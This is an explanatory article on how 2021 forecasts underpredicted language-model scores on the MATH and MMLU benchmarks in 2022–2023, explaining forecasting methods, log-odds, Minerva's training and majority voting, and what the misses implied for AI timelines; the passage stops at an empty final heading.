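# How far 2021 forecasts underpredicted language model benchmark results in 2022 and 2023, and what that implied for AI timelines

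## What were the forecasters asked to predict?

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at UC Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI systems would do on several standard tests over the next four years. Two of the tests were for language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from very large amounts of text and can therefore write answers to questions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. By the first deadline, in June 2022, the best scores on both were above the ranges the forecasters had given, and OpenAI's GPT-4 widened the gap in 2023.

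The misses drew attention outside forecasting contests because many people treat benchmark scores as evidence about how soon far more capable AI will arrive. If paid forecasters could underestimate a single year of progress by this much, expectations for the next few decades might also be too low.

In the contest described in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), forecasters predicted the state of the art on each benchmark on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, and the state of the art is the highest credible published score at a given date. The forecasters therefore had to predict the best score that anyone would publish for any system by each deadline, which one group with a good idea could raise.

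### MATH

Steinhardt had helped write both tests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them kept for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high school students, are level 5.

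Most of these problems require more than standard school methods. In one of the shorter ones, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows, which is one group, or two different colors out of four, which makes 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 groups, so the answer is 7. An easy mistake is to count pairs among six objects, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 because it treats the yellow marbles as different from one another.

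The model must put its final answer inside a marked box, and a program checks whether it matches the reference answer, allowing for harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a missing unit. A mostly correct solution gets no credit if a slip at the end makes the answer wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also show a model reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, which exact matching counts as fully correct. Because an answer can be almost any number or expression, blind guessing scores close to zero.

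To measure human performance, the team gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and calculated by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), one who was indifferent to it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The other two each solved 18 (90%). One had competed several times in the US national olympiad, and the other had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost points only through small arithmetic errors.

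Nearly every statement about human performance on MATH relies on these six students, who are weak evidence for it. They were not a representative sample, and on 20 problems a 40% score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. One guess, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, is that most college-educated adults would get "well under half" of the problems right. That seems plausible, given that the student who scored 40% was working on a doctorate in computer science.

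The best model in the MATH paper scored 6.9%, solving about 15% of the easiest problems and about 4% of the hardest. It was a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained further on millions of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has more than a hundred times as many parameters, but it scored only 5.2% when they gave it eight solved examples and no further training. They concluded that larger models alone would not get far on MATH.

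### MMLU

MMLU tests what a model has learned from its training text. Students gathered its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions range in difficulty from elementary mathematics to professional law. An easy one asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76, since both ends count). A hard one describes a patient whose blood calcium is low after thyroid surgery and asks which vessel the surgeon damaged.

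Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and raw scores overstate how much a test taker knows. If a test taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 44% therefore corresponds to knowing only about a quarter of the answers. This is a rough guide, because real test takers can often rule out an option or two. MATH needs no such correction because guessing there scores close to zero.

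Hendrycks and colleagues report two human scores for MMLU. Workers without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. For subjects with questions from an exam that had published results, the team used the 95th-percentile score, such as about 87% on the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made what they call an "educated guess". The average therefore describes a hypothetical person in the top 5% of test takers in all 57 subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now score above 90%.

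The contest was about the state of the art on MMLU, which was 48.9% in 2021. The MMLU paper reported that score for UnifiedQA, which had extra training on other question-answering tests and, at 11 billion parameters, was much smaller than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models*, the December 2021 paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, still listed 48.9% as the best earlier result. Accounts of the contest, including the one in Planned Obsolescence, often give the starting point as 44%, which was GPT-3's score (43.9%). Any gain measured from GPT-3 is five points larger than the same gain measured from the state of the art.

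The right baseline looks like 48.9%, though a higher score may have existed at the time of the contest. A copy of the official MMLU leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with additional training. The entry cites the original 2020 GPT-3 paper but doesn't date the result. The result probably came after the contest, because the entry is for the full 175-billion-parameter model, and the MATH paper notes that OpenAI's service then let outside users give additional training only to versions of up to 13 billion parameters.

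A difference of a few points on MMLU should not carry much weight, because a score depends on how the model is prompted as well as on the model itself. GPT-3 scored 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with five examples per subject. UnifiedQA lost several points when the team removed a formatting marker from the end of each question. Such differences persisted as the test became famous. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complain that model makers frequently produce their scores in inconsistent ways, which makes the scores hard to compare.

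### What a forecast of a score contains

A forecaster who expects "about 20%" next June has said nothing about how surprising 30% would be. The contest therefore asked for probability distributions, which spread a total of 100% over the possible results. Here is an invented one for the best score on some test a year from now:

| Best score next June | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 5% | 5% |
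| 10% to 20% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% to 35% | 45% | 95% |
| Above 35% | 5% | 100% |

The median, here 20%, is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The 90% interval runs from 10% to 35%, with one chance in twenty that the result falls below it and one in twenty that it falls above. The percentile of the actual result is the running total at that score. A result of 20% would be at the 50th percentile. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, a result of 14% would be at about the 23rd (5 plus four tenths of 45).

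In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded his own 2022 predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but neither result should have surprised him.

A well-calibrated forecaster should see results fall outside the 90% interval one time in ten, and about half of those should be above it, so one such result does not prove that a forecast was bad. The distance from the interval also matters. In the invented forecast, 36% and 80% are both above the interval, but 36% is only slightly above it, while the forecaster considered 80% extremely unlikely.

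When asked for probabilities, forecasters might exaggerate their certainty to look clever or hedge to avoid embarrassment. Steinhardt notes that professional forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, which gives them their best expected result when they report exactly what they believe.

The simplest such rule penalizes the squared error. Take the yes-or-no question of whether the best score will exceed 20%, and let the forecaster report a probability p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. Now suppose the forecaster privately believes that the chance is 0.2:

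- Reporting 0.2 gives an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.
- Reporting 0.05, to sound sure, gives 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825.
- Reporting 0.5, to play safe, gives 0.25.

If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected squared penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. This wouldn't hold if the penalty were the plain error, which is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.2 would then expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.2 but only 0.2 by reporting 0, so the rule would reward claiming more certainty than the forecaster had. To grade a whole distribution, an organizer can ask the yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and add up the squared penalties.

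### From scores to timelines

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI of some stated level arrives. It is like the forecast in the table, but with years instead of scores, and people usually quote only the median. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about the long-run effects of AI, gave a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By "transformative" he means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record) in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, saw a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060 (their median). They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence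 exists. "Transformative", "advanced" and "general" mean different things, which may explain some of the difference between two people's timelines.

A forecast of next June's MATH score can be checked next June, but an AI timeline of 2060 may take decades to check. Anyone with a timeline has some view, perhaps a vague one, of how fast AI improves. If that view also yields predictions about test scores, and the scores keep coming in higher than predicted, then the view probably underestimates the pace of progress, and the timeline based on it is probably too long. This is the main reason people treat benchmark results, especially surprising ones, as evidence about timelines. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) treats trend extrapolation as only one noisy method among several, alongside economic models, comparisons with similar past events,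 and expert judgment.

The inference is weakest at one point, because nobody knows which score on MATH or MMLU, if any, corresponds to transformative AI. Karnofsky devotes part of his series to the problems of forecasting from trends in "AI impressiveness". Combining many tests helps only somewhat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks into one scale and comes close to a single graph of AI progress. To explain what its rising lines meant, he listed things AI systems had done, such as reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

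## What did the 2021 forecasts say, and how far off were they?

### The contest and its rules

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for the Hypermind contest, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023). The contest had six questions, two about how much computing power different countries and organizations would use and four about benchmarks. For the benchmarks, Steinhardt's group chose MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can identify the action in a short video. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it.

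*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) quotes the rules for the two language benchmarks. On MATH, developers could train a model on anything except the test problems, and the model could write out its working before answering. The model did not have to be public, but the score had to appear in a paper, which could be a preprint, or in an official announcement from an industry lab. MMLU had the same publication rules but excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data. Steinhardt would decide doubtful cases on MATH, and a public leaderboard would settle those on MMLU.

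These rules did not limit how many attempts a model could make at a problem, which made a large difference in 2022. Google's model Minerva set that year's MATH record. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva scored 33.6% when it wrote one solution per problem and 50.3%, the score that counted, when it wrote 64 and submitted the most common answer.

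The rule on training data lowered the 2023 result. In an OpenAI paper, a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics scored 69.6%. A better method of choosing among solutions, from the same paper, added about ten points, but Steinhardt didn't count it because it was trained on data that the rules excluded.

### Forecasts and results

The table gives the forecasters' central estimates, made in August 2021, next to the best scores that counted by each deadline.

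| Benchmark | Deadline (June 30) | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| MATH | 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 |
| MATH | 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least 38.6 |
| MATH | 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 42.8 |
| MMLU | 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 |
| MMLU | 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% | 23.0 |

The MMLU forecasts are averages over 73 forecasters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, reprints them. Chinchilla set the 2022 MMLU record and GPT-4 set the 2023 one. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, later copied the contest's rules for its own questions. It settled the 2023 part of *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* at 69.6% and the 2023 part of *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on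 the Massive Multitask dataset* at 86.4%. Both results match the contest site's figures.

Some entries are marked "at least" because a record cannot fall. The MATH record for June 2024 must be no lower than the one for June 2023. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users for the best score by the start of 2025 and resolved at 94.8%, which gives a higher lower bound for 2025. OpenAI had reported a score of about 95% for its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The MMLU record was at least 86.4% at both later deadlines for the same reason that the MATH record could not fall.

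All the forecasts in the table were too low. The MATH record in June 2022 was already well above the forecast for June 2024, and the record in June 2023 was above the forecast for June 2025. Yet in August 2021 Steinhardt had found the MATH forecasts surprisingly high. He wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, though he assumed the forecasters were right.

### How large the misses were

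The first-year forecasts were too low by 37.6 percentage points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU. Forecasters expected the MATH record to rise 5.8 points from 6.9%, but it rose 43.4, about seven and a half times as much. They expected the MMLU record to rise 8.2 points from 48.9%, and it rose 18.6, a little over twice as much.

Measuring misses in percentage points is simple but becomes misleading near the ends of the scale. The forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so no result could have exceeded it by more than 48 points. The 2025 miss therefore could not look much larger than the 2022 miss, however good the models became.

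#### Position in the forecast distribution

Both first-year results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, so each was above the 95th percentile of its forecast. Exact percentiles would mean little this far into the tail, because they depend on how the contest software drew the curve there. For MATH, Cotra says the forecasters considered any score over 20% extremely unlikely, and the result was about 50%. That score was in the middle of their range for 2025, which ran from about 40% to 60%, and the 2023 result was above that range.

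If the four benchmark results for 2022 had been independent, the chance of two or more landing above a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile would have been about 1.4% (1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³). The true chance was higher because the results weren't fully independent: better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The contest software also restricted how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted.

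#### Years ahead of schedule

Because the contest had four deadlines, each result can be matched to the date when the forecasters expected it. They expected scores on MATH to rise from 31% in June 2024 to 52% in June 2025. Linear interpolation puts 50.3% at (50.3 − 31) / (52 − 31) = 0.92 of the way through that year, around the start of June 2025. Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about 2.9 years early.

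The 2023 result is harder to date on the forecasters' schedule, which stops at 52% in mid-2025. Steinhardt said in 2021 that their trend was consistent with about 80% by 2028. A straight line from 52% to 80% in mid-2028 reaches 69.6% in the spring of 2027, nearly four years after OpenAI's team did. Extending the forecasters' average pace on the log-odds scale described below gives August 2026, a lead of about 3.1 years. So the lead on MATH grew by between a few months and a year during the second year of the contest.

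MMLU results were less far ahead of the forecasts at first. Chinchilla's score, published at the end of March 2022, was already higher than the forecast for June 2023, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted in their paper. The forecasters expected a gain of 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. At that pace, the record would have reached 67.5% in early 2024 and 86.4% in early 2027, which puts the actual results about 1.7 years ahead in June 2022 and 3.7 years ahead in June 2023. The second figure depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. The forecasters expected percentage-point gains on MATH to accelerate, and if they expected the same on MMLU, the lead was smaller.

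#### Log-odds

The remaining measure uses log-odds to correct for the compression of the percentage scale near 0% and 100%. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Going from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does going from 90% to 96%, because both multiply the odds by roughly 2.7.

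For MATH in the first year, the arithmetic is as follows:

- The starting score of 6.9% has log-odds ln(0.069 / 0.931) = −2.60.
- The forecast of 12.7% has log-odds ln(0.127 / 0.873) = −1.93, a predicted gain of 0.67.
- The result of 50.3% has log-odds ln(0.503 / 0.497) = 0.01, an actual gain of 2.61.

The actual gain was 2.61 / 0.67 = 3.9 times the predicted one. The forecasters expected the number of right answers per wrong answer to roughly double within the year, but it doubled nearly four times.

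For MMLU, the answer depends on whether the starting point is GPT-3's 44% or the record of 48.9%.

| First-year gain in log-odds | Predicted | Actual | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, from 6.9% | 0.67 | 2.61 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, from 44% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, from 48.9% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

Starting from the lower score, 44%, adds the same amount to both gains, which brings their ratio closer to 1. This common choice therefore makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, and 2.3 is the fairer figure. Correcting for guessing, by first converting each MMLU score into the share of answers a test taker would have to know, only lowers the ratio starting from 48.9% to 2.2.

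The annual gains that forecasters predicted on MATH also look much steadier in log-odds than in percentage points. In percentage points they were 5.8, 8.3, 10 and 21, which suggest that the forecasters expected progress to accelerate sharply. In log-odds the same gains were 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88. The predicted gain over all four years was 2.68 in log-odds, and Minerva alone achieved a gain of 2.61.

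In the second year, accuracy on MATH rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, a gain of 0.82 in log-odds. The forecasters had predicted 0.60, so progress was about 1.4 times as fast as expected. The larger surprise on MATH had come in the first year. On MMLU it came in the second, when GPT-4 raised accuracy from 67.5% to 86.4%, a gain of 1.12 against a predicted 0.26, or more than four times as fast as expected.

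Equal steps in log-odds may not be equally difficult. The last few problems on a test may be much harder than the rest, or may have wrong reference answers that no model can match. Still, log-odds are fairer than percentage points for comparing a benchmark that started at 7% with one that started at 49%. On that scale, both forecasts underestimated the first year's progress by a factor of about two to four.

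### The result that arrived on deadline day

The most quoted of these comparisons, a result of 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%, depended on when Google released Minerva's result. Steinhardt reported that the release came on the exact day the 2022 forecasts resolved, and that he had heard this was a coincidence. Cotra dates the paper one day earlier, to June 29. On either date, a delay of a day or two would have moved the result into the following year's question.

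The published record would then still have been 6.9%, the figure from the original MATH paper more than a year before, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. Anyone reviewing the contest that July could have concluded that the forecasters were slightly too optimistic about mathematics, even though the same models would have existed and the same research would have been finished.

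That conclusion would have been wrong about what the models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran MATH on davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%. This too was above the forecast, with a log-odds gain of 1.16 from the starting score, 1.7 times the predicted gain. So even without Minerva, somebody with access to OpenAI's service could have set a record of about 19% by running the test and publishing the score. It seems nobody had, and the published record stayed at 6.9% while the models improved.

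A forecast of the state of the art is therefore partly a forecast of when people will run tests and publish papers. When only one or two papers a year set records, the published score can stay flat for a long time and then jump, which is why Cotra calls progress on MATH "lumpy". A forecaster in August 2021 had to allow for a real chance that no record-setting paper would appear by June, and that lowers the central estimate. But the same lumpiness also makes a very large jump more likely, so it doesn't justify a narrow upper tail.

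The timing of Minerva's release matters much less over two years. If Google had published in July 2022, Minerva's 50.3% would have counted toward the June 2023 deadline, for which the forecast was 21%, and the OpenAI team's 69.6% would have beaten both by that deadline anyway. A one-day delay would have changed the 2022 forecast from 37.6 points too low to 5.8 points too high, but the first score above 50% would still have arrived about 2.9 years before the forecasters expected it. The lead in years is therefore better evidence about the forecasters' view of progress than the difference on a particular date.

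Models beat the MMLU forecast well before the deadline. Forecasters had predicted 57.1% for June 2022, and less than four months later, in December 2021, DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0%. DeepMind's Chinchilla followed in March, three months before the deadline. Without Chinchilla, the forecast would still have been too low, but by only 2.9 points.

### The two vision benchmarks

The forecasters did much better on the other two tests. For June 2022 they predicted 73.0% on Something Something v2, and the best system scored 75.3%. On adversarial CIFAR-10 they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, the only one of the four results below its forecast. Steinhardt judged that both results were somewhat in the tails of the forecasts, but still in ranges the forecasters had given reasonable probability.

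| Benchmark, June 2022 | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The errors on the vision tests were small in either unit and in opposite directions, which counts against the idea that the participants were too cautious about AI in general. Both of their large errors were on tests of language models, where a few laboratories were training much more capable systems that year. The MATH and MMLU results are therefore stronger evidence about language models than about fields such as video recognition or robotics.

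Steinhardt found a more worrying pattern in the same four results. Performance on the three capability tests improved faster than predicted, while performance on the fourth test, CIFAR-10 with altered images, improved more slowly. The fourth test measures robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when someone is trying to make it fail, which he treated as a safety property. He thought this suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. That may well have been true, but the robustness result is weak evidence for it, because the shortfall was 3.8 points on one image test in one year and fell within the range the forecasters considered plausible.

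### What Metaculus users were forecasting in 2021

Metaculus also took forecasts on MMLU. On September 28, 2020, the month the benchmark appeared, it opened the question *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*. Forecasters predict a date instead of a score, so their forecasts cannot be compared directly with Hypermind's 57.1% for June 2022. In a later forecast, the community's median date was July 28, 2025, with half of the probability between November 2024 and September 2026. GPT-4's average of 86.4% in 2023 had evidently not settled the question, so "competency" there required more than a high average by the standards of 2021.

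Barnett's question on the best MATH score by 2025 opened on December 13, 2021, four months after the Hypermind forecasts and half a year before Minerva. Its 76 forecasters ended at 95%, and the result was 94.8%. This accuracy is little evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until January 1, 2025, and forecasters could update after OpenAI reported o1's score.

The result is more useful as a check on the Hypermind schedule. Six months before the last deadline, the record MATH score had risen by ln(0.948 / 0.052) + 2.60 = 5.5 in log-odds since the start of the contest, about twice the 2.7 that forecasters had predicted for the whole period. That is a large error, but the ratio is well below the first-year ratio of 3.9.

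In the summer of 2021, Metaculus users had little reason from past results to think their AI forecasts might be too low. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, cited in Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of the site's record on AI, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased toward expecting faster progress than occurred. Steinhardt published the Hypermind forecasts one month later.

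## Why did scores on MATH rise so much faster than expected?

### The extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters

The evidence available in August 2021 suggested that progress on MATH would be slow. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained four sizes of GPT-2 on mathematics exercises, and the larger ones did only slightly better.

| GPT-2 parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
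| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

They assumed a log-linear trend, in which accuracy rises by the same number of points every time the number of parameters grows tenfold. On that assumption, they concluded, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. The smallest and largest models are enough to reproduce this figure:

- Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a factor of 15, or log₁₀ 15 = 1.18 tenfold increases. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
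- Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases.
- Since 1.5 billion is about 10⁹·², the answer is 10⁹·² × 10²⁶, or roughly 10³⁵.

Sixteen months later Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion parameters, which is 5.4 × 10¹¹.

A straight line in percentage points is a poor choice near the bottom of the scale, but that was not the main problem. Even if log-odds rise steadily instead, extrapolating from the same two models gives about 10¹⁹ parameters for a score of 40%, almost twenty million times as many as Minerva has.

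The trend line predicted the effect of size alone fairly well. Extended to 540 billion parameters, it gives 10.2%, and PaLM, the general language model of that size that Google announced in April 2022, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-2 had trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had only seen four solved problems in its prompt. But it suggests that the mistake was an unstated assumption that researchers would change only the size of their models. Hendrycks and colleagues had concluded that progress would need new algorithms if the trend continued. Researchers then changed the training text, let models write out their working, and gave them many attempts per problem, none of which required a new kind of model.

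The MATH paper gave some evidence that training text mattered more than size. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters trained on the exercises scored 5.4%, while a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters and no such training scored 5.2%, so the exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. But adding about three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website did not help the 0.3-billion-parameter model, whose score went from 6.2% to 6.0%. A careful reader in 2021 could have expected better text to raise scores but doubted that ordinary mathematical writing would do so.

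### Writing out the working

People solve competition problems by writing down intermediate steps. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their best model, GPT-2, write a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They attributed this to a "snowballing effect", in which one mistake throws off all the text that follows, and added that written steps could start to help once models made fewer mistakes.

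Fewer mistakes would matter so much because errors compound across steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step it finishes correctly 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A moderate improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore make written working greatly improve a model's results where it previously hurt them.

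Nobody had published a test of whether this had already happened in larger models, so all the evidence about written working on MATH came from small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the full-size GPT-3 eight examples with answers but no solutions, for lack of space, and limited its output to 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalls that the forecasters had only these GPT-2 and GPT-3 results to work from.

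The missing evidence was published in January 2022, five months after the contest opened. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved examples that included the intermediate steps, so that the models would write out steps too. One test question described a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its examples showed only answers. When the examples included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

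This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered immediately, as GPT-2 had. The method more than doubled the largest GPT and PaLM models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The result Hendrycks and colleagues found for GPT-2 therefore did not hold for models a hundred times larger.

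Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning in words, its accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Writing the reasoning after the answer also left accuracy about the same. The benefit seems to come from writing out the intermediate results before the answer.

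Chain-of-thought prompting did not solve MATH by itself. PaLM's 8.8% already included written working.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained models of three sizes and reported MATH scores before the extra training, after it, and with majority voting. In majority voting, the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer.

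| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest model scored 43.4 points above the old record of 6.9%. PaLM contributed 1.9 of those points, the extra training 24.8 and voting 16.7. Measured in log-odds, the extra training accounts for 63% of the rise and voting for 27%. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are counted, and the table has no result for PaLM with voting but no extra training.

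#### The training text

The new text came to 38.5 billion tokens, a little more than half from research papers and the rest from web pages containing formulas. Minerva's largest version trained on 26 billion tokens, less than one full pass through that text.

How the team cleaned the web pages mattered as well as how many it collected. Web pages store formulas as code, which programs that extract training text often discard. Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the formulas, so Minerva was trained on equations along with the sentences around them. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists this among the reasons for Minerva's success, because earlier collections had often filtered out mathematics and LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to type formulas.

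A fairly small model trained on the right text was enough to beat the forecast. The smallest Minerva, which had 8 billion parameters and received 14 days of extra training, scored 14.1% with a single attempt per problem. That was higher than the score of PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and higher than the 12.7% that the Hypermind forecasters expected from the best system in the world.

Training text also changed how much model size helped. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, Minerva's single-attempt score rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, more than eight times the rate Hendrycks and colleagues had measured in GPT-2. Repeating their calculation with the two largest Minerva models gives about 5 trillion parameters for a score of 40%, compared with their estimate of 10³⁵.

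Training on MATH's own 7,500 training problems did not improve Minerva's score. It raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%, but the Minerva of the same size started at 14.1% and its best score afterwards was 13.4%. Another group, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), later used a similar recipe in *Llemma*. They continued training a publicly available model on scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code, and it did better than Minerva on MATH at equal size. This is not an exact replication, because they started from a different model, but it makes it unlikely that Minerva's result depended on something specific to Google.

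#### Why voting helps

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* introduced majority voting for written solutions in March 2022, three months before Minerva. The method requires no further training. The model generates text with some randomness, so each attempt at a problem can use different steps, and a program picks the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per problem, voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

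Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. The right answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. In the problem about Tom's marbles, the right answer is 7 and a common mistake gives 15. Suppose ten attempts give 7 three times, 15 twice, and 6, 9, 10, 12 and 21 once each. Only three attempts are right, but 7 is the most common answer, so the model gets the problem right.

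The number of attempts matters because a small sample can produce the wrong winner by chance. Suppose that the model answers 7 with probability 0.3 and 15 with probability 0.2, and that every other answer is rare:

- In 64 attempts it gives 7 about 19.2 times and 15 about 12.8 times, an expected lead of 6.4 votes.
- The standard deviation of that lead is √(64 × (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1²)) = 5.6 votes.
- The expected lead is 1.14 standard deviations above zero, so 7 wins about 87% of the time.

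Voting over 64 attempts raises the chance of getting this problem right from 30% to 87%, and 256 attempts would raise it to about 99%. But if the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, with probabilities of 0.3 for 15 and 0.2 for 7, voting over 64 attempts lowers the chance of success from 20% to 13%. With more attempts, the voted answer to each problem becomes either almost always right or almost always wrong, and the total score approaches the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

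The benefit of voting levels off as the number of attempts grows. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy on MATH that a very large number would give. Voting roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer at all three sizes of Minerva, which suggests that it drew on each model's existing ability to a similar degree.

The models could also solve many problems that majority voting got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva reached the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. Some of these answers were lucky, but after checking a sample by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model found a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems. Its score with majority voting was 43.4%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes the same gap in other models. The share of problems solved at least once keeps growing over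 thousands of attempts, while voting stops improving after several hundred.

### Ability that nobody had measured

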